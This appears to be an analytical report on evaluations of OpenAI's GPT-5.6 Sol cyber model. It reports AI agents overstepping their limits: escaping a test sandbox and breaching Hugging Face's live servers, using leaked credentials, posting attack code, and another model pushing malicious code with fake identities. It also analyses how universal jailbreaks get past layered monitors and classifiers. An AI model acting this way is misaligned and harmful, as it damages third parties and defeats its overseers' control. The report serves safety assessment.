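Even with that allowance, Sol scored much lower when it had to finish an exploit than when it only had to find a flaw and trigger it. The benchmarks use different flaws, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But Sol also struggled to finish exploits in OpenAI's longest and most open-ended test.

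### VulnLMP

OpenAI uses VulnLMP to look for Critical capability. The company gave Sol the source code of widely used, well-protected programs, including browsers, along with a large amount of computing power and software for pursuing many lines of investigation at once. Unlike CTF puzzles, these programs were not guaranteed to be exploitable. Sol had to choose where to look, build its own tools, discard misleading crashes and try to turn a genuine flaw into an attack.

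OpenAI treated a crash only as a lead. To earn more credit, Sol had to produce a reproducible result, and a verifier outside the model's control had to confirm its effect on security. Without such a rule, a model could find many crashes that are useless to an attacker and report each one as a breakthrough.

Sol ran research campaigns that lasted several days. It wrote inputs that triggered real bugs, stripped those inputs to the essential parts, reproduced the crashes and explained their causes. In the strongest runs, it also gained some control over a flaw's effects. It could make a program reveal or change memory, or depart from its normal sequence of instructions. Security researchers call this kind of controlled ability an exploit primitive.

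A primitive is one component of an attack. Browsers have several layers of protection, so an attacker usually has to combine several primitives to get from a malicious web page to control of the computer. A full-chain exploit combines all the primitives needed to do this. Sol did not independently produce a working full-chain exploit in VulnLMP, and the verifier confirmed no other result at the Critical level. Sol also did not produce a working exploit of critical severity for any tested program in its standard configuration.

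OpenAI identified judgement in exploit development, rather than breadth of search, as the main bottleneck. Sol had trouble choosing which leads to investigate deeply, turning crashes into exploit primitives, and recognising when a bug could only make a program stop. More computing power can widen a search, but it probably helps less when a model pursues the wrong leads.

Sol improved on GPT-5.5 even here. It used fewer tokens to identify promising leads and dead ends, and in one case it gained control over a memory flaw that GPT-5.5 could only use to crash the program.

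It is less clear how independently Sol worked. OpenAI says the campaigns were supervised and redirected over time, but not whether people or software did this. It also did not publish the number of programs, the number of runs or the computing budget, so outsiders can't tell how thoroughly OpenAI tested Sol before concluding that it could not do the job.

### Irregular's tests on current products

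Irregular tested Sol on three sets of tasks, without the cyber safeguards OpenAI uses for the public product. In the newest set, FrontierCyber, the targets are current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with their normal defences on and no planted flaws or prepared routes to them. Testers give the model a goal they can verify, such as reaching data it should not be able to read, and it has to work out how to get there.

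Sol solved 19 of 197 of these challenges, or just under 10%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* stresses that each success was a real compromise of a commonly used system. The counts by difficulty appear in OpenAI's card:

| Predicted difficulty | Sol | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 of 44 (11%) | 3 of 44 (7%) |
| Medium | 10 of 77 (13%) | 5 of 80 (6%) |
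| Hard | 4 of 67 (6%) | 3 of 69 (4%) |
| Elite | 0 of 9 | 0 of 12 |

Sol did slightly better on the medium challenges than on the easy ones. Irregular estimates difficulty before a run, but nobody can know in advance how hard an undiscovered flaw will be to find. Sol's score of zero on the nine elite challenges is also uncertain, because a model with a 28% chance of solving each one would still fail all nine about one time in twenty.

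GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 205 challenges, about 5%. If the challenges were independent, a gap as large as the one between Sol and GPT-5.5 would occur by chance about one time in ten. Irregular called Sol's offensive skills slightly stronger than GPT-5.5's, while OpenAI's exploit benchmarks suggest a larger improvement. This may be because ExploitBench and ExploitGym start from a known flaw, while in FrontierCyber the model has to find one first.

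#### New flaws in widely used products

Irregular described three of Sol's successes only in general terms because some of the flaws may still be present in systems people use. It reported all the vulnerabilities to the parties responsible for the products.

One flaw was a zero-day in a widely used open-source database. Someone with a restricted, read-only account could use it to run commands on the server and, in some set-ups, read and change all the data. Irregular estimated that an experienced specialist would need several days to find and exploit it.

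Another zero-day affected several current phone models from a major manufacturer, including phones with the latest security updates. A malicious app could exploit it to read, change or delete files belonging to other apps. The owner would only have to install the app.

The third flaw was not quite a zero-day, since the software's developers had added a fix to their source code 55 minutes before Sol's run began, but they had not yet shipped it to users. Sol had a working exploit five hours after the developers made the fix, and the corrected version came out four days later. A software maker that publishes its source code may therefore have only hours between writing a fix and facing an exploit.

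These results show that Sol could do more than find fragments of exploits, at least on some targets. They alone do not establish a new level of danger, because GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe of the flaws. Sol's average cost per success was about the same as GPT-5.5's or slightly higher.

#### Longer operations and staying hidden

CyScenarioBench tests models on multi-stage attacks. Sol solved 7 of the 11 scenarios at least once, including one that GPT-5.5 never solved, but its average success rate across all 11 was only 28%. If Irregular gave every scenario the same number of attempts, Sol's success rate on the seven it solved was about 44%.

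Irregular's Atomic Challenges are short tasks with a single objective. Sol solved all 22 of the medium and hard ones at least once, as GPT-5.5 had. Sol averaged 98% on attacks in simulated networks, 91% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 56% on evasion (avoiding detection by security tools).

The weakness in evasion matters more than a single low score might suggest, because a real intruder has to stay hidden throughout an attack. Irregular also found that Sol was limited in attacking hardened targets, coordinating the parts of an operation, and turning a discovery into something an attacker could use. Sol did worse on tasks that needed consistent reasoning over a long period or quick decisions.

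OpenAI's own cyber range tests support the same conclusion, although it ran them on the August version of Sol. A model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 trials, and Sol passed 10 of 12. OpenAI reported that Sol failed one scenario about getting past a firewall and another about intercepting network traffic. GPT-5.5 had passed the firewall scenario, so the newer model was not better at everything. Because a single success was enough to pass, the results show that Sol could complete ten of the scenarios but not how reliably.

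### The case for High and against Critical

Sol qualifies as High if it can automate both finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations. Its CTF score passed OpenAI's threshold, but Irregular's evidence is probably stronger. The database and phone flaws were in widely used products, and Sol found and exploited them without a prepared route. OpenAI also counted Sol's partial success in VulnLMP as important evidence of High capability.

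To reach Critical, a model must either develop zero-day exploits across many hardened critical systems or carry out a novel attack from a broad goal. Sol did not produce a full-chain exploit in VulnLMP, which is evidence against its meeting the exploit criterion. Its low scores on FrontierCyber also suggest that it could not exploit many such systems.

Irregular's zero-days are the best evidence that Sol meets the definition. Someone could reasonably call the database server a critical system and the fully updated phones hardened ones. But an attacker would first need an account on the database or an app on the phone, and Sol failed about nine in ten challenges. Sol had the ability in some cases, but not as broadly as the definition requires.

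A failed test is also weaker evidence than a successful one. Sol might have built a full-chain exploit with a better agent program or more time, and OpenAI could not test every combination. A rating below Critical therefore means OpenAI tested for the ability and did not find it.

In tests led by human experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI also compared Astra and Sol on 20 recent vulnerabilities in the V8 JavaScript engine. Astra ran its own code in the engine far more often than Sol did, while producing far fewer tokens.

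OpenAI also gave the August version of Sol a High rating, citing measured capabilities similar to the July version's. Its CTF score was 97.06%. OpenAI reported no new VulnLMP result for it, so the case against rating it Critical depends largely on that similarity.

### Unsanctioned actions in an AISI test

In late July, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them, 122 times in all. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the models internet access so they could download tools. On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system. They stopped the runs within about an hour.

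AISI found 19 actions outside the permitted scope in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI's investigation has found no resulting real-world harm.

OpenAI (2026) reported in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* that Sol used an access token that another company's model had left in public, and registered accounts with outside internet services. Sol also put attack code on a server it had made reachable from the internet. The server setup did not work, and OpenAI reported no evidence that any real system contacted the server.

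AISI had deliberately opened the internet connection, so Sol did not break out of its test environment. The permitted targets were simulated, but AISI had not told the models what they were allowed to do on the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the model to conclude that no permitted solution existed.

The incident is better evidence of how Sol behaves when stuck than of how well it attacks. Sol showed it could open accounts and set up services on the live internet, which are useful skills for an intruder, but neither action got it closer to its goal. One run in 35 is a poor basis for estimating a rate. Even if the runs were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from below 0.1% to about 15%, and Sol's run was not independent because it used something another model had left behind.

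In a separate test by Irregular, an OpenAI model exploited a real website. A configuration error had connected the test to the internet, and the fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain. OpenAI did not say which model was involved. The flaw the model exploited appeared to be basic, so the case shows more about how easily a simulated exercise can become a real intrusion than about advanced skill.

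### The Hugging Face incident

A much larger intrusion had happened earlier in July. OpenAI was running the ExploitGym test on Sol and on a research model it never intended to release, with production classifiers off and cyber refusals reduced. The agents were not supposed to have access to the public internet, but some got out through a previously unknown vulnerability and went looking for the test's solutions at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

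Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers. According to OpenAI's technical report, they also obtained company credentials and some internal data, downloaded four private code repositories, and gained administrator-level access to part of the infrastructure. They went from running code in one place to controlling machines across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

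The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a real organisation with working defences, before its security team detected and stopped the activity. Unlike Hugging Face, AISI's range The Last Ones has nobody watching the network.

OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its models' role on 21 July, in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, naming Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". It cited AISI's range results for models such as Sol and wrote that the incident implied "these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings".

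That conclusion holds for OpenAI's models taken together, but it is weaker for Sol alone. The later technical report attributes the intrusion primarily to the research model, which developed the main line of attack. Sol's part was smaller:

- One Sol agent reproduced an exploit that the report had already described, and ran code on a different Hugging Face server. It obtained temporary credentials, but the system denied its attempts to reach more sensitive areas.
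- Others used credentials from Hugging Face's live systems to read small amounts of protected data. In one case the agent copied the data to a public page.
- Another confirmed that some users' exposed login details worked and created a new repository on the site.

Sol agents also used a message board that the agents had improvised to share discoveries. OpenAI did not explain whether the agent that reproduced the exploit worked it out independently or learned it from the others. If it learned the exploit from them, the episode shows that Sol could carry out a known attack on a live system, which is much easier than inventing one. Either way, Sol gained unauthorised access to a live system, which the simulations alone could not have shown it would do.

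Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, argued in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that the ability involved should have surprised nobody. It pointed to ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and Irregular's tests, which had all suggested that the best models could find flaws and combine them into attacks on realistic systems. The argument is sound for frontier models in general, but Epoch AI published it one day after the first disclosure, before OpenAI had explained how little of the intrusion Sol had driven.

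The benchmarks were less useful for predicting that the models would attack a real company. OpenAI later simulated the situation using ExploitGym's hardest tasks. It found that Sol, without production safeguards, tried to access off-limits infrastructure in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did. Astra is the more capable attacker, so this behaviour does not simply increase with skill.

The incident also gives some reason to question the rating. OpenAI concluded that autonomous agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments", which is close to the wording of the second criterion for Critical. The agents had only a narrow goal, to solve their test, and they found their own way to a company nobody had told them to attack. If Sol had done all of this alone, the case for rating it Critical would have been strong.

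Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) raised a different doubt, which concerns the safeguards a High model needs and would remain even if High is the right rating for Sol. In February, OpenAI had argued that its framework requires extra protection against a model's own misbehaviour only when High cyber capability is combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The models in the Hugging Face incident reportedly operated for days, which would seem to meet that condition.

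OpenAI published the July system card on 9 July, two days before the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers, so the incident could not have informed the original rating. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 7 August, repeats that OpenAI assessed Sol as High and not Critical, but does not mention a new assessment in light of the intrusion. Sol's limited part in the intrusion is consistent with the High rating. However, the agents were sharing tools and credentials, and OpenAI's tests of Sol alone could not measure what it might do in such a group.

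## Did jailbreaking weaken the model, and how much did the safeguards stop?

The tests of Sol's attack skills used a model that had not been jailbroken, and several ran with the filters off. Someone seeking forbidden help from the public product may get less than the scores suggest, because the jailbreak may make the model worse at the task or the safeguards may block the jailbreak. OpenAI published measurements of both effects, but not for AISI's jailbreaks.

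### The jailbreak tax

A jailbreak changes a request, often by adding instructions or by putting the question in an unusual way. The model has to handle that extra material as well as the task, and may do the task worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss its name. They defined it as the share of a model's normal accuracy that disappears under a jailbreak:

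tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) ÷ normal accuracy

If a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly but only 60% under a jailbreak, the jailbreak tax is 25%. The calculation excludes refusals, because a refusal means that the jailbreak failed, not that the model became less capable.

Answers to dangerous questions are hard to grade, so Nikolić and colleagues made models refuse harmless maths and biology questions, jailbroke them, and checked their answers. Across eight kinds of jailbreak, the loss of accuracy, known as the "jailbreak tax", ranged from almost nothing to 92%. In one case the model wrote out its full working, made a mistake about pay rises halfway through, and answered 7 instead of 20. Because some jailbreaks caused almost no loss, the loss came from the particular jailbreak and not from the refusal training. Larger models did not lose less accuracy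 than smaller ones.

Newer models do lose less capability when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, some from AISI's testers, on five models made by their employer, Anthropic. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy on biology questions, while the strongest, Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort, lost 7.7%. Most of that 7.7% came from one DNA cloning benchmark, where Opus lost about a quarter of its accuracy. It lost an average of about 3.5% on the other four benchmarks.

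Those were multiple-choice questions, whereas useful help with hacking takes many steps. Zhu and colleagues also ran a small agentic test, again in biology, using a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by an average of 40%, with individual losses from 1.7% to 75.6%. They call this result preliminary, partly because a more skilled attacker might adapt the jailbreaks to long tasks with less loss of performance. They advise developers not to rely on this loss when arguing that a model is safe to release.

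Earlier research suggested that jailbreaking a model like Sol would cause a small loss of capability on single questions and possibly a large one on long tasks. If AISI's jailbreaks preserved Sol's capabilities on offensive cyber benchmarks, as its remark suggests, OpenAI cannot count on that loss to make a jailbroken Sol harmless and must rely on its safeguards to prevent harm.

### What each layer looks at

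OpenAI protects Sol with five layers, which draw on different information:

| Layer | What it examines | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The request and the conversation around it | Make Sol decline |
| Activation classifiers | Patterns inside Sol while it writes an answer | Pause the answer for a separate check |
| Topical classifier | Messages, to see if they concern cyber or biology | Pass the conversation to the safety reasoner |
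| Safety reasoner | Sol's response, compared with a list of threats | Block the response |
| Account enforcement | An account's behaviour over time | Restrict, suspend or ban the account |

Internal patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes the activation classifiers separately for Sol and Terra. It applies the system that pauses answers only to higher-risk uses. Sol's topical classifier combines a part that reads the model's internal activity with an updated version of the classifier OpenAI used for GPT-5.5. A flag from either part sends the conversation to the next stage.

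The safety reasoner, not the topical classifier, assesses whether a request is harmful. The classifier identifies only whether a request concerns cybersecurity, which is true of both a student's question about encryption and a criminal's request for malware.

OpenAI considers activity across multiple conversations when it enforces its rules on an account. It said in June that this helps separate persistent malicious behaviour from legitimate security work, since the two can involve similar technical questions. Once an account passes a risk threshold, an automated system may review it in more depth, and in some cases a person does. OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, apply stricter blocking or suggest that the user apply for trusted access, before resorting to a suspension or ban. Businesses that build products on Sol can attach an identifier to each of their users, which lets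 OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole business.

### How the layers scored

OpenAI tested refusal training on two sets of cyber requests, without the monitors. It reported that Sol scored 0.981 on examples from real use and 0.998 on artificial ones, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.928 and 0.975. OpenAI did not define this score, but in the neighbouring biology test the equivalent figure is the share of responses that were not unsafe. If the cyber score means the same thing, Sol responded unsafely to about 1.9% of the examples from real use, compared with 7.2% for GPT-5.5.

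OpenAI reported that its monitoring system flagged 80.6% of the cyber cases it should have flagged and 94.8% of the biology cases (its overall recall), so it missed about one in five cyber cases.

OpenAI deliberately made this test hard by including borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that its investigators wanted the system to catch, and artificial examples of behaviour it had not seen in use. The 80.6% therefore does not estimate the share of real misuse that the system catches. That share could be higher, because many harmful requests are cruder than those in the test, or lower among people who use jailbreaks.

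OpenAI did not publish a false-alarm rate with the recall figure. Recall alone doesn't show whether a monitor is useful, because one that flagged every message would have perfect recall. OpenAI wrote that Sol's cyber safeguards block "roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity" than those of previous models. It also warned that they can obstruct harmless work, so an unknown part of the increase may be harmless activity. The safety reasoner performed about as well as GPT-5.5's in offline tests, so the increase probably came from other parts of the system, such as the new classifiers or stricter rules about what to block.

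The prompt and generation checks may have missed mostly the same cases. The system caught 74.9% of cases when judged on prompts (what the user writes), 79.8% when judged on generations (what the model writes), and 80.6% overall. Suppose the overall figure counts a case as caught if either check flags it. If the checks missed cases independently, both would miss only about 5% of cases (0.251 × 0.202), and overall recall would be about 95%. The reported figure is less than one point above the better check alone. OpenAI did not explain how it combined the checks, so the overlap is only an inference, but it is a reason not to multiply the success rates of different layers.

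OpenAI seems aware that its safeguards could fail on the same requests. For biology, it wrote that it trains refusals separately from the classifiers to "decorrelate" the safeguards. It did not describe doing this for cyber.

#### Which layer does most of the blocking?

Later tests help separate refusal training from the filters, because OpenAI removes the system-level guardrails for some vetted users. It has published how often Sol completes several kinds of request with and without them:

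| Type of request | Usual safeguards | System-level guardrails removed |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced attack techniques, such as chaining exploits | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Security exercises that imitate an attacker | 8% | 66% |
| Code proving that a flaw can be exploited | 5% | 90% |

The figures for advanced techniques come from OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Sol completed few of these requests, and removing the guardrails made almost no difference, so refusal training alone was enough to stop nearly all of them. The low rates are not explained by a lack of skill, because GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialist version of Sol that OpenAI built partly by training it to refuse less, completed 95.0%.

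The other figures, from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), show the opposite pattern. With the guardrails off, Sol complied with most requests for exploit code, and the filters did nearly all of the blocking. Defenders need such code to check which flaws are urgent, so these completion rates also measure how much legitimate work the filters stop. The filters are the main barrier to exploit development for anyone without special access, and AISI's jailbreaks allowed long tasks in that area.

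OpenAI also believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion. The agents in that incident ran with the production classifiers off, and no user was trying to jailbreak them. These tests are some evidence that the safeguards can stop an undisguised attack, but they reveal little about whether the safeguards can stop a disguised one.

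### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Sol scored 0.998 on a refusal test, yet AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of its testing. Both results are possible because the test measures average performance on a fixed list of requests, while an attacker can choose the requests, learns from each failure, and needs only one method that works.

Repeated attempts improve an attacker's chance of success even if the attacker learns nothing from failed ones. If each attempt independently has a 98.1% chance of getting a safe response, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.981^50, or about 62%. Skilled testers should do much better, since they don't pick their attempts at random. If a successful method is universal, it will also work for many other requests.

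OpenAI's own adversarial tests show how large the difference can be. The company had attacker models write prompts designed to jailbreak earlier GPT models, and then tried the prompts on newer ones without the production safeguards. OpenAI reported these refusal rates for the cyber prompts, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Refused | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.0% | 51.9% to 62.1% |
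| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 53.9% to 64.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | 88.4% to 94.4% |

About four in ten of the prompts got past Sol's refusal training. OpenAI cautions that the older models are expected to score low because the prompts target models like them. It also cautions that the scores do not represent ordinary traffic, which is fair, although an attacker's requests are not ordinary traffic either.

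Sol's refusals had improved clearly over GPT-5.5's on the two ordinary test sets but hardly at all on these prompts. OpenAI also found Sol similar to GPT-5.5 in a test where the attacker adapts over several turns and the model passes only if it withstands every attack in a given budget. These results fit OpenAI's statement in September that it concentrated on system-level safeguards for GPT-5.6 and invested further in the model's own refusals for Astra.

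These findings probably did not surprise OpenAI, which argued in its June announcement that protection that works only against a fixed list of known attacks is not robust enough for a frontier model.

### The CyberGym experiment

OpenAI ran one experiment that measured both a jailbreak's effect on the model's capabilities and the strength of the safeguards against it. OpenAI tested the best universal jailbreak from its automated search on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. The attacker had to get past the safeguards across hundreds of tool calls, which are commands and other actions the model takes during a task.

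| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Sol without the jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, blocking off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, blocking on, before further fixes | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, blocking on, after further fixes | 0% |

With blocking off, Sol scored 83.0 with the jailbreak and 83.6 without it, a relative loss of 0.7%, compared with an average loss of 40% in Anthropic's agentic test. The two tests used different models and tasks, but the choice of jailbreak probably matters as well. Zhu and colleagues averaged over nine jailbreaks, including some that greatly reduced capability, while OpenAI reported only its best. An attacker would also use the best one available, so OpenAI's figure is more relevant for judging a serious attack.

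Blocking by the safeguards then reduced the success rate from 83.0% to 10.0%, preventing about 88% of the successes. The jailbroken model still finished one long task in ten, which may be enough for someone who can choose among targets or try again.

After the fixes, attempts using the jailbreak solved 0% of the tasks. But OpenAI already knew this attack and had used it to decide what to strengthen, so the result shows that the fixes worked against this jailbreak and doesn't measure how well they would work against one OpenAI has not seen. AISI was finding new jailbreaks in every round of its own testing, although OpenAI did not explain when those rounds took place relative to this experiment. OpenAI also did not publish the number of tasks. With 100 tasks, for instance, a result of zero would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%.

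The experiment does not isolate the effect of refusal training. Sol solved 83.6% of the tasks without a jailbreak, but OpenAI did not specify whether this was Sol with its normal refusal training or a version with reduced refusals. If it was the normal version, Sol did most of the tasks without refusing, so the jailbreak had few refusals to overcome. If it was the reduced-refusal version, the baseline does not measure how often the normal version would refuse.

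There is also no result for Sol with blocking on and no jailbreak, so it is unclear how much the jailbreak helped against the filters. It added ten percentage points if the filters would have stopped every ordinary request, but only two if ordinary requests would have succeeded 8% of the time.

### Does every extra turn multiply the cost?

Arithmetic shows where OpenAI's claim about exponentially rising costs comes from. Suppose, for illustration, that the safeguards block 80% of harmful turns, each independently of the others. One harmful turn then gets through 20% of the time, three in a row get through 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), and ten in a row get through about once in ten million attempts.

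The 80% is close to the monitors' measured recall on a test set, which is not the same as their blocking rate in a live attack. The 0.8% is not an estimate of how often an attack on Sol would succeed.

The attacker's effort rises this steeply only if a block sets them back, for example through a ban, and not if they can retry the blocked turn.

The argument also assumes that the turns are independent, and with a universal jailbreak they aren't. If one jailbreak in five defeats the safeguards on every turn and the other four always fail, the safeguards still block 80% of turns on average. But 20% of three-turn sequences succeed, 25 times as many as if the turns were independent, and so do 20% of hundred-turn sequences.

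The CyberGym result looks more like this second picture. About 12% of the successes survived blocking (10.0 ÷ 83.0), even though the tasks took hundreds of tool calls. If a task took 200 calls and each had an independent 80% chance of being blocked, practically none would have survived. A 12% survival rate would require a chance of about 1% per call. That figure is not a measurement of the monitors, since many of the calls may have looked harmless by themselves, but the jailbreak clearly did not face a new and equally difficult check at every call.

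The same dependence can help the defender, because a fix that stops a universal jailbreak stops it on every turn and for every request. This may be why a few more mitigations reduced the figure in OpenAI's example from 10.0% to zero.

In the same passage, OpenAI also claimed that needing a jailbreak for each turn makes the model perform worse, but it gave no measurement. The 40% average loss in Anthropic's agentic test offers some support, because most of the jailbreaks tested reduced performance much more over a long task than on single questions. But OpenAI's own universal jailbreak hardly reduced performance. The per-turn argument is therefore a reasonable case for paying less attention to one-off jailbreaks, but not to the kind that AISI found.

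### Automated search and private testers

OpenAI looked for universal jailbreaks using both automated search and human testers. The automated search used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, measured in Nvidia A100 hours, which is about a month of computing on a thousand of those chips. OpenAI committed to continuing this search after release.

The number of GPU-hours measures effort, not how thorough the search was. OpenAI did not publish how many universal jailbreaks it found, or how their success rates compared with the best one's. AISI's experts often needed only hours to develop theirs, which suggests that human testers with inside information can find weaknesses that a very large automated search missed or that remain after its findings are fixed. The comparison is loose because GPU-hours and hours of expert work are different units of effort.

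GPU-hours are also a poor way to compare one release with the next. For Astra, OpenAI reported about 200,000 GPU-hours for one measured portion of its automated testing, which counts only the computing used by the model under attack, not by the models attacking it. OpenAI also said that its newer attacking models find more with the same amount of computing.

The four private red-teaming organisations combined human experts with automated methods. OpenAI used CyberGym, ExploitBench and other benchmarks to test whether the organisations' jailbreaks could support an agentic task. It reported mitigating everything they found, but did not publish the number of findings, their severity or the benchmark scores. The private tests therefore add little to what the CyberGym experiment shows about the strength of the safeguards.

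OpenAI published more about the equivalent tests of Astra. Four private organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required both a gain against its policies and a check on how much capability survived the jailbreak. Cyber jailbreaks reported in earlier testing produced no qualifying exploits on ExploitBench. But OpenAI's own searches for new techniques found further jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and the company had to add more mitigations.

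When OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol in September, it applied the same safeguards it had described for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model itself refused 79.8% of the adversarial cyber prompts, compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

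## Could a real attacker have done the same?

A well-funded criminal or state group could probably find a jailbreak like AISI's, but it would probably take them much longer. So far there is no confirmed case of an outsider jailbreaking Sol and using it in a cyberattack. Evidence since July suggests that many attackers have little reason to try, because cheaper models will do the work without a jailbreak.

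### Why the finding may overstate the risk

AISI's testers got internal feedback on each attempt, so they learned something about the safeguards even when an attempt failed. An outside attacker would see only that Sol declined or that its answer stopped.

Such feedback can save a lot of work. A lock with three dials of ten digits each has 1,000 combinations, and a thief who learns only whether the lock opened may have to try them all. If the thief also learns after each try which dials are correct, ten tries are enough. Sol's safeguards change over time and have no single right answer, so this example shows why inside information helps but not how many hours it saved AISI.

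The testers also had OpenAI's permission, whereas a member of the public could lose their account. OpenAI may take action over repeated attempts at chaining exploits or large-scale vulnerability research, which is roughly what testing a cyber jailbreak involves. It can also act against groups. *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* (TechRadar, 2026) reports that when OpenAI banned accounts behind a scam operation in Cambodia, it also blocked new registrations.

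Finally, the system released to the public differed slightly from the one AISI jailbroke. OpenAI worked on fixes for the reported jailbreaks before launch. It also has a rapid response team and continues to test the released models. An attacker who came across one of AISI's jailbreaks in August might have found that it no longer worked.

### Why the finding may understate the risk

Expert work is cheap enough that an attacker could take far longer than AISI and still find the effort worthwhile. Suppose AISI needed eight hours for a jailbreak, and its inside information made the work 50 times faster. An equally skilled outsider would then need 400 hours, which is ten weeks for one person working full time, or two weeks for a team of five that can divide the work evenly. By early December, Sol had been public for almost five months, longer than either would need.

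The factor of 50 is only an illustration, and OpenAI's fixes could undo weeks of an attacker's progress. But an intelligence service could still develop a jailbreak without the inside information, unless that information helped by a factor of far more than 50.

AISI also told OpenAI what it had found. Criminals would keep a working jailbreak to themselves, so OpenAI would have to notice their activity or discover the same weakness on its own. A jailbreak that gets past the monitors may also trigger few of the warnings that lead to an account review.

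Bans make a search for a jailbreak harder, but an attacker can open more accounts. If the search took 2,000 blocked attempts and OpenAI banned each account after 20 of them, the attacker would need 100 accounts. An organised group could easily open that many. OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to one campaign to copy the abilities of the model behind ChatGPT, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026).

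Attackers can also disguise their location. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the banned users had hidden theirs with VPNs. OpenAI caught both groups, so its enforcement works at least some of the time, but both had already used the product by then.

AISI also expected testers to find similar jailbreaks after the fixes, but its forecast doesn't establish how quickly an outsider would succeed.

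The lack of inside information and the threat of a ban are serious obstacles for a lone attacker with limited skill and a few accounts, but they matter much less to an organisation with specialists, money and time. The practical risk therefore depends on who could find a jailbreak and what they could do with Sol afterwards.

### OpenAI's cyber threat model

A threat model describes who might attack, what they might do and what currently holds them back. OpenAI gives priority to three catastrophic scenarios:

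- an intrusion into the control systems that run industrial equipment
- an attack that can spread by itself through a widely used computer system
- an intrusion into international banking that costs billions of dollars.

OpenAI names mid-tier states, terrorist groups and criminal organisations as examples of who might attempt such attacks, but thinks they currently lack the technical skill, staff time, hardware or money to succeed while evading defences. It judges that the improvements in GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 "do not necessarily collapse the bottlenecks", especially for attacks on hardened targets.

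That judgement allows for exceptions, because a model can remove some bottlenecks more easily than others. Sol can supply technical knowledge and do work that would otherwise take an expert's time. It cannot supply specialist hardware, and it helps with a small budget only by making some of the work cheaper. A group that lacks only skilled staff would therefore gain more from Sol than a group that lacks everything on the list.

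OpenAI is also concerned that individuals and small groups with moderate skill and few resources might attack many poorly defended targets, hoping that some attempts succeed. It describes the models' improved ability as "broad but shallow" and thinks it could work at scale against such targets. OpenAI designed the safeguards to prevent this kind of widespread exploitation as well as the three catastrophes.

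### Who would gain most from a jailbroken Sol?

Sol's published results suggest it would help most with attacks on many poorly defended targets. It usually completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network without defenders, but failed about nine in ten of Irregular's challenges on current products.

Low reliability matters less to an attacker who doesn't care which targets they breach. Suppose an attack works one time in ten. Someone who must break into one particular bank will probably fail, while someone who tries it on 1,000 small companies can expect about 100 successes. An automated agent makes attacks on that scale more practical, because a human attacker would run out of time long before the thousandth company.

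The catastrophic scenarios require more, because a self-spreading attack needs a flaw that works on one machine after another without anyone's help. Neither of the two zero-days that Irregular described meets that requirement, since one required a database account and the other required the phone's owner to install an app. Sol also produced no working critical-severity exploit in OpenAI's longest test.

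A major bank intrusion would probably require attackers to stay hidden while they carried out a long plan, and Sol did comparatively badly at both in Irregular's tests. Its usefulness against industrial equipment is harder to judge because OpenAI published no separate score for such targets.

Skilled groups could still use Sol for part of an operation. OpenAI's February 2026 report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* noted that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of their work. An expert team could use a jailbroken Sol to search for flaws, then handle the stealthier steps without it. That would save the team time even if Sol could never complete the attack alone.

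Moderately skilled attackers would gain most from Sol's help, but they would probably have to get a universal jailbreak from somebody else. If a jailbreak circulates widely, OpenAI can obtain it too, and a single fix may stop it for everyone. A jailbreak that a small group keeps secret would last longer but help fewer people. OpenAI would worry most about a skilled group that finds a jailbreak and uses it for many less skilled customers without revealing it.

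### Evidence since the launch

#### OpenAI's misuse reports

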